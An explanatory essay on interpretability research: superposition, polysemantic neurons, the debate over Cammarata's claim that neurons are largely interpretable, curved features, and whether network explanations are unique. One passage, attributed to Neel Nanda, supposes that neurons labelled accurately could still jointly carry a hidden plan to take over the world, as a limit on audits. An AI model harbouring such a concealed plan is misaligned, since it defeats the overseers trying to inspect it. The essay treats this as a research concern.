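Every network has limited width, but this limits the number of features only if the network stores them as directions. A thousand activations with eight bits each can hold 8,000 bits, while specifying which 40 of 100,000 features are active takes only about 500. Dimensions are scarce because layers process their inputs mostly through linear maps, which cannot decode an arbitrary code. The number of neurons can also matter less in a mixture of experts, where most neurons are idle for any one token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition because they can have more neurons dedicated to single features. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

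Sparsity is plausible for features such as "this text mentions a certain village", but "this token is a noun" is active very often. The basic toy experiments also made features independent, while real features occur in clusters. For example, a text about a river is more likely to mention a boat. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can reinforce the correct reading, instead of acting as noise, if features vary together so strongly that m or fewer underlying patterns account for all their variation. Overlap between "river" and "boat" would then help a decoder, and a reader who treated it as an error to remove would misdescribe the code.

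Even if all three premises hold, they show only that superposition would be useful. A trained network might instead leave out rare features, as the toy networks did when a feature's importance was low enough. The toy experiments make superposition a serious possibility, but the researchers chose the features in those experiments and could inspect every column of W. In a language model, they have no list of the features or of the directions that represent them. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with superposition but could have other causes.

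Shi and colleagues cite evidence from trained language models. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons identified one compound almost perfectly. A shared code would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

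Liu and colleagues looked for another sign of superposition in how a model's error falls as the model gets wider. They modified the toy model to control the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the error came mainly from features the network had left out, and how it fell with width depended on how common the features were. With strong overlap, the error came mainly from interference. The mean squared cosine between directions is then about 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the error also fell as 1/m for a broad range of feature frequencies. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

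They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, they measured the overlaps in the final matrix, which turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for the part of the error that does not depend on model size, they found that the remaining error fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width would cut this remaining error by about 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the toy model.

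The close agreement is only indirect evidence that superposition is the cause. Some overlap in the final matrix is inevitable because it has many more token directions than dimensions. Another toy model, in which many units do the same noisy task and their errors average out, also predicts that error falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues reply that this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that error from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate to explain the exponent.

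Shi and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in error. They also note that the measurements cover only the final matrix. The candidate features there are tokens, so people can list them, but no such list exists for the intermediate layers.

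## Whether a single neuron stands for one thing

The neurons in a model's layers are the closest thing to a ready-made list of candidate features. Some are easy to label, such as the neurons in language models that respond to French text and little else. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One responds to half a dozen short word sequences with no evident connection. Observing that a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on the observer, who has to judge which inputs are unrelated.

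Researchers have proposed several causes:

- The layer may be in superposition, which forces some neurons to take part in several features.
- The features may lie along rotated axes, as in the earlier code with neurons A and B.
- Training may have mixed the features by accident, which Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. The weights start out random, so a neuron can happen to respond weakly to two features, and training can strengthen both responses even when other neurons are free.
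- The researcher's tools may be too poor to show what the inputs have in common.
- The meanings may be related because they grew from one root during training.

Two features can share a neuron by chance even when a layer has far more neurons than features. Suppose each of 100 features lands on one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one on average, even though at least 900 neurons go unused.

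The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also includes, among the possible causes of polysemanticity, networks that store features non-linearly and networks that build representations without separate features. The cause matters because studying single neurons won't help if the features' axes are rotated relative to the neurons, but it is worth continuing with better tools if poor tools are the problem.

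### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in the blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). They had hoped to understand the network by naming its neurons and tracing the connections between them, but neurons like this one made that difficult.

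Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later supported it by using sparse autoencoders to split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. But that result doesn't rule out other explanations, because a method designed to find finer parts could also split a neuron whose meanings are related.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. He looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, searching for one thing they might share, and concluded that it detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face has this shape, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge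 Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

People can find a common property in almost any short list if they search long enough. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that a hidden order may exist, but it shows equally well how easily an observer could make one up. The V-shape account has more support because it also covers what the neuron does not respond to. A drawing of a bare V, with no cat or car, would be a cleaner test, and a full description would also have to cover the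 cat legs.

Cammarata also withdraws another piece of evidence from InceptionV1. In 2019 he and Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" where it would rarely interfere with anything else, so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models come close, but they were added up by a probe, which cannot establish that later layers add them up too.

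The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed the least promising, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that trained its deep layers badly. He made changes that are now standard, without altering the model's size or training data, and then found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If neurons had responded to mixtures of things because there were too few neurons, the mixtures should have remained. The result is strong evidence against that explanation for this layer, provided that other people would judge the neurons as he did.

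### How OpenAI scored its explanations

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first received short texts along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a phrase describing what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only this phrase and some text, and estimated the activation at each token. Finally, the researchers compared the estimates with the real activations. A perfect match scored 1, and unrelated estimates scored about 0. OpenAI also grouped similar explanations and asked GPT-4 to name each group (Willison, 2023).

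This test is demanding because the phrase has to predict both when the neuron responds and how strongly. A neuron can also fail because GPT-4 misses the right explanation, or finds it but estimates the activations badly.

The share of neurons that passed depended on the threshold. Cammarata gives 1.7 per cent as the project's highest figure, about five times the share that scored at least 0.8. He adds that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for human raters, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

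### Recursive generalization

Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis. In his view, networks ordinarily learn by grouping related things, and superposition would require a second principle, under which a network that ran out of neurons would combine unrelated things simply because they don't interfere. He thinks the first principle explains nearly everything researchers have found.

He argues that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning extends to related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and the phrase would seem unrelated, but the neuron's history connects them through "diy", which abbreviates the phrase.

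Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things until someone examines them more closely. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too, according to his account, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes. In another case, an automated tool reported unrelated meanings for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

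These cases changed what he looks for. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as gates that let some information through and keep other information out. On this view, a neuron with two or three related meanings is one unit with a few grouped uses.

He also applied the new approach to GPT-2 XL. From a random sample of 500 neurons, he estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the gap between this figure and 1.7 per cent. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave even higher figures.

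| Source | Model | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with an explanation scoring at least 0.8 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's 2023 project | GPT-2 XL | Interpretable neurons, on the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

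Of the other poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent.

As thezvi points out, the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent measure different things. The earlier figures show how well a phrase predicted a neuron's activations, while the later ones reflect a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron could pass the second test and fail the first, for example if "mentions of ships" describes it correctly but does not predict which mentions activate it most. The describers also changed, from GPT-4 to the AI tools of 2026. Part of the rise must be real progress in description, but nobody can tell how much from these figures.

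### What a neuron pole leaves out

The neurons in many current models multiply two readings of their input, so an activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a first post from a pseudonymous group, calls each of these signs a neuron pole. Cammarata's audit judges each neuron's two poles separately.

Judging a neuron's two poles separately makes sense, because positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the stream. But it also makes a given success rate easier to reach. If 10 per cent of poles fail at random, about 19 per cent of neurons have at least one pole that fails. A neuron can also have two unrelated meanings, one at each pole, and still count as two successes.

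Each pole of the code h = f1 − f2 from the previous section has a single meaning, yet the code is a textbook example of superposition. A high share of poles with a single meaning therefore cannot rule out superposition, even among the neurons themselves.

Cammarata warns against relying on any single score. The share of neurons judged to stand for one thing depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent among strong activations in the small sets he has examined more closely.

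### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first tested whether the model depends on only a few neurons at a time. For each token, they set the most weakly activated 92.2 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

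Tigges and colleagues asked how many roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons caused each of its strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

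This method changes what "one thing" means. Two texts can belong to the same mode because the network processes them in the same way, even if a human reader sees nothing in common between them. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the network computes, but a neuron with one mode may still need a long description.

The third group of tests assessed the descriptions of neurons, which AI agents wrote after running experiments on them. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that the test could undo. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything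 in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Comparison with random text is an easy test, because the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. The substitution test is more informative because a description that is too broad predicts activations in the wrong places. The synthetic texts show that the descriptions also work outside the data that suggested them. Together, these two results support the claim that neurons have describable functions, at least when they are strongly active, much better than the 90 per cent figure does.

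### Tests from outside Goodfire

inneratom-ai repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to go through those involved in a single token.

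The group also questions how far Goodfire's figure generalises. The test left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model. Even a neuron that is rarely active could mix unrelated things, so sparsity alone does not show that a neuron stands for one thing.

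A neuron's effect on the output may be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, examines the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes "John" in both cases, but an automated description of its inputs does not mention the name.

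Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that many mixtures are only apparent. But the test would not detect a neuron that contributed one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because it would never add both at once.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. Although nobody designed these neurons as detectors, they generally did better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that categories people care about, such as "harmful", often do not match a single neuron.

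### Loose standards and incomplete pictures

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata counts the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" as one root with offshoots. A stricter judge could count two meanings, because a reader who knows only that the neuron is active can't tell which of them is present.

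This disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. An explanation of how the neuron's meanings are related may be enough for someone who wants to know what the network has learned, but someone who wants to use the neuron as an alarm needs to know what triggered it each time.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. As Hindustan Times describes it, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal this.

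The technical paper's sparsity result does not remove the worry, because it measures average error. A change that destroyed a behaviour found in one text out of a million would barely affect the average. testingthewaters (2026) likewise argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of prompts matters, since one purpose of this research is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

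### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if every neuron in GPT-2 XL had exactly one meaning, the residual stream would be in superposition as long as those meanings were distinct and later layers could distinguish them. Each of the model's 307,200 neurons adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream, which has only 1,600 numbers per token. That is 192 vectors for every dimension, so they cannot all be at right angles.

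Each neuron could therefore stand for one thing even if the code between the layers were heavily shared. Such neurons would still help a reader trace information from one named neuron to another. But the interference in the stream would be the same as before, both for a person who looked only at the stream and for the next layer's neurons, which take their input from it. Conversely, a layer full of polysemantic neurons may have no superposition, as the rotated code shows.

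### Measurements that would separate the causes

The proposed causes predict different things when researchers retrain a network, widen it or follow it through training.

| Proposed cause | Measurement | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Train wider and narrower versions on the same data | Unrelated meanings share neurons in narrow versions and separate in wide ones |
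| Rotated axes | Search for a rotation of the layer's activations | One rotation gives every feature its own axis, without interference |
| Accidents of training | Retrain from other random starting weights | Different meanings share a neuron each time, even with neurons to spare |
| Poor tools | Test an improved description on new inputs, including near misses | One short description predicts the activations |
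| Related meanings | Examine saved copies of the network from throughout training | New meanings grow out of earlier ones, and similar groupings recur after retraining |

Cammarata compared versions of his modified InceptionV1 that differ in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This contradicts the idea that any network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. It does fit the toy networks in one respect, because they also left out features that were not sparse enough. Language models may have many more rare features than an image classifier, so the same experiment on a language model would be more informative.

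*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. If neurons are the natural parts of a network, most of these parts are specific to one training run. Those neurons could still be readable, because two runs might divide the same subject in different but equally sensible ways. Checking whether things that share a neuron in one run also tend to share one in another would show whether they share it by accident or because their meanings are related.

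The dispute over the 70 and 1.7 per cent figures would be easier to settle. Researchers could have current AI systems describe the same 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and score the descriptions by the 2023 method. They could do the same for random directions from the same layers as a control, in case a capable describer can find a plausible meaning for anything. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim. To be decisive, the study would have to fix in advance the weakest activation that counts and the criteria for treating two meanings as one.

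## Features with no unique division and no human name

An auditor has to decide what counts as one feature before counting the neurons that represent it. But the network's representations may divide equally well into several different lists of features, in which case better tools would not reveal a single correct list. Separately, a feature may be clearly distinct but match no human concept. Either problem can occur without the other, since several equally good lists could all consist of familiar concepts, and a network with only one possible list could have unfamiliar features.

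### The claim that features are directions

Many attempts to list a network's parts rely on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that real language models also follow the equation h = Wf, in which each active feature adds its own direction to the activation vector. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a simple sum of a few of these representations at a time.

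Experiments support a modest version of the hypothesis, that networks store many features as directions. A stronger version is that networks store everything they represent this way. If that were true and every feature had a simple meaning, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Making a model safe by listing its features and checking each one for danger would require both conditions to hold.

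The successes so far do not establish the stronger version, because a method that searches for directions can miss anything the network stores in another form. A network can also have knowledge without any part that stores it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program may well represent the board, but it needs no feature for the rule that knights move in an L shape. The rule may exist only in the way many weights respond to many positions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, also searches through possible continuations before it moves. If it chooses a move because of the thousands of positions it examined, perhaps no single part of it represents the reason.

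Some parts of a network may have a clear role but no meaning of their own. Programmers often use a counter to record how many times a step has run. If a network had such a counter, a person would learn little about it from the texts that activate it, because it tracks the computation rather than the text.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), however, proves that the division into features is unique under one formal version of the hypothesis, in which the feature values are accessible from the activation vector. Anyone who doubts that a model has a single correct list of features must therefore reject either the equation or the assumptions behind the proof. The paper acknowledges that some readers may take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

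### Days on a circle

The days of the week are the best-known example of a feature that does not fit on a line. Suppose a network stores them in two numbers, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn further round a circle. Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A reader who treats the first number as a feature cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday. Rotating the axes does not make the two numbers independent, because their squares always add up to 1.

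Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift would split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first split, and different breeds of dog of the second. A feature that allows neither split is irreducible, and a reader has to treat it as one part with several dimensions.

To find such features, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few directions out of a large set. An autoencoder tends to cover a curved feature with many similar directions, so they grouped similar directions and looked at the shape of the activations that each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model.

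The circle suits the task because adding two days means turning two sevenths of the way round, and the day after Sunday is automatically Monday. By intervening on the activations, Engels and colleagues found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months. Each circle lies in a flat plane defined by two directions. It therefore contradicts the claim that every feature is a line, but not the broader idea that networks add up features from separate, fixed parts of the activation space.

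Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle represents time continuously, with a day's early hours closer to the previous day and its late hours closer to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models and found something closer to seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation round the circle in equal steps, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The changes were smoother when they intervened close to the output.

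They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the hour in "It was {time} on {day}" moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations also clustered around the seven days.

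Because there are only seven states, a reader could describe the same points as one circular, two-dimensional feature with seven values, or as seven overlapping one-dimensional features, exactly one of which is active at a time. Both descriptions reproduce every activation. The first is more useful for explaining how the model adds days, and the second for detecting Tuesdays.

A similar choice arises for quantities with many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has placed on the line, although it receives only tokens. It represents the count as a position along a curve, and a family of features covers the curve, each active over part of it. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons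 in animal brains that respond to particular locations.

Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can estimate how much room remains. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the model, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion misleads a person. Someone could list the features accurately and still easily miss that they form a curve, which matters because the twist acts on the whole curve.

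### Regions instead of directions

Another proposal, by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, is to divide a network by region, because a direction can have different effects at different strengths. Suppose a feature has strength s, and two later neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 2). At strengths 1, 2 and 4, their activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 2). Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 doesn't change the direction of the later activations, but doubling it again does. Scaling up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar eventually made the classifier label the picture a cheetah.

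Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that produce the same on/off pattern across all the neurons form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Within a polytope, the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant, so moving in a given direction changes the output in the same way everywhere. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one neuron's setting and usually have similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore suggest treating a group of nearby polytopes as the basic unit of meaning.

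"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" gives mixed evidence for using polytopes to interpret networks. It groups similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most groups have a single meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping activations only by which neurons are on or off also produces meaningful groups. But directions extracted from GPT-2 with a standard method mostly have a single meaning too, even across many polytopes, so polytopes seem to supplement directions rather than replace them. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so listing them all is impractical. And the division into polytopes is exact only for piecewise linear operations, such as ReLU, whereas many current models use neurons that multiply two values together.

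### Many explanations of one small network

The choice of parts also affects which algorithm a network appears to follow. A simple example is XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. At least two short recipes compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The outputs are identical, so a researcher who wants to know which recipe a network uses has to look inside.

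Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

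A neuron can fit several logic gates because its activations can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron has inputs A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If a reader counts any activation above 0.2 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but if the threshold is 0.7, it computes "A and B". The other neurons in the circuit narrow the choice, but usually leave more than one possible reading.

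Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them always produced the same output as the corresponding change to the algorithm's step. This test is stricter because it requires interventions, yet they found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

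As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate how much the explanations differ, because they count the same algorithm again whenever it fits a different set of neurons. The networks also had far more capacity than their task required. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model, which uses its neurons for many tasks, may therefore have fewer explanations, but nobody can list them all to check. The uniqueness theorem does not settle this either, because it concerns the features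 in a single vector, and several algorithms could still connect the same features.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who only needs to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model reached a decision by an acceptable route cannot treat two explanations as interchangeable if only one includes a forbidden step. A similar problem arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, which can find different features in the same model from one training run to the next.

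### One skull, two networks

A task can have an orderly solution that training does not find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so a reader can see everything the neuron does.

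One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose the parents of the next generation, and an algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Visitors had no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layered design new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

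In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several separate places, and entangled because it mixes things that should be independent.

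A tidy code can look messy when a reader uses the wrong axes, as in the earlier example of neurons A and B. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined the trained network along other axes and changed its weights in random directions. The trained network still looked tangled, while the bred network still produced meaningful variations.

Both networks perform the same task, so the task cannot be the only cause of the tangle. Gradient descent may not be the only cause either. In earlier experiments, Woolley and Stanley used the breeding algorithm without human guidance to reproduce existing Picbreeder pictures, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that optimizing directly for a fixed target tends to produce disordered networks. The order in which a network learns features may also matter. Among the skull's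 ancestors, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, before any picture resembled a skull, and the later networks inherited it.

Human choice could also explain why the bred network is so easy to label. Visitors would tend to choose pictures whose small variations looked interesting, and so favour networks whose weights control things that people notice. An orderly network that arose without such choices might have parts that are just as separate but much harder to name.

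Evidence of the same disorder in language models is less direct. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different methods for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, because it had learned either one general method or enough separate ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) finds the more striking evidence of tangled codes in older or smaller models, and also reports regular patterns of activation that suggest language models represent some topics well.

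Disorder causes problems even for people who never look inside a network. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained picture networks to change a small part of their picture, for instance by opening the skull's mouth and closing it again. After 30 rounds, the bred networks largely preserved the rest of the picture, while the conventionally trained ones visibly damaged it. This advantage disappeared when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, which suggests that training used the extra capacity in disorderly ways.

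There may be more than one orderly way to represent the same data. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a V-shaped graph, y = |x|, where a network is trained only on points between −1 and 1. A zigzag that repeats forever fits those points too. One network could represent the slope of the V as a separate part, another could represent the frequency of the zigzag, and the data would not favour either.

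### Concepts that people have not learned

AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from it. They showed four top grandmasters positions that typified these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

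The study had only four participants, all among the world's best players, so it does not show that ordinary players could learn the same concepts. The grandmasters' improvement also does not prove that they learned the network's concept, since a strong player might find the right move by different reasoning. But it is evidence that people can learn a concept that has no name. Chess also makes such tests unusually easy because a player's answer can be compared with a strong move, whereas most features of a language model have no such answer to compare against.

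Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 for coining new words for concepts of this kind. Chess players, for example, use "zugzwang" for a position in which a player has to move although every move makes things worse, which saves them from describing the situation each time. A new word for a network's concept could do the same, but people often choose different words even for things they all know. They would also have to learn the new word's meaning from examples, and they might apply it to new cases differently from the network.

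A feature may also lack a name because nobody has looked at it closely enough. The cat-and-car neuron seemed to have no single meaning until Cammarata proposed that it detects V shapes, which people easily understand. The hypothetical counter is a harder case because its name would have to describe a step in the network's computation, which would mean little to someone who didn't know the rest of the computation.

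### Whether different networks arrive at the same code

If unrelated networks ended up with the same code, the code would look less like an accident of training and more like a natural division of the world, which people might share. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations grow more alike as the models become larger and better, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the models all approximate the same underlying reality.

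*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested for convergence by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. Comparing activations number by number would be meaningless because the models have different neurons and often different widths. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations converge to.

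The main challenge comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), which argues that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeping the best score gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the scores that shuffled data would produce.

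*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, measures comparing the overall arrangement of the items showed little trend with model size, but measures comparing each item's nearest neighbours still showed a clear one. Larger models agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. For example, two models might both place "boat" nearest to "ship", while one places "loan" three times as far from "ship" as "boat" is, and the other places it thirty times as far.

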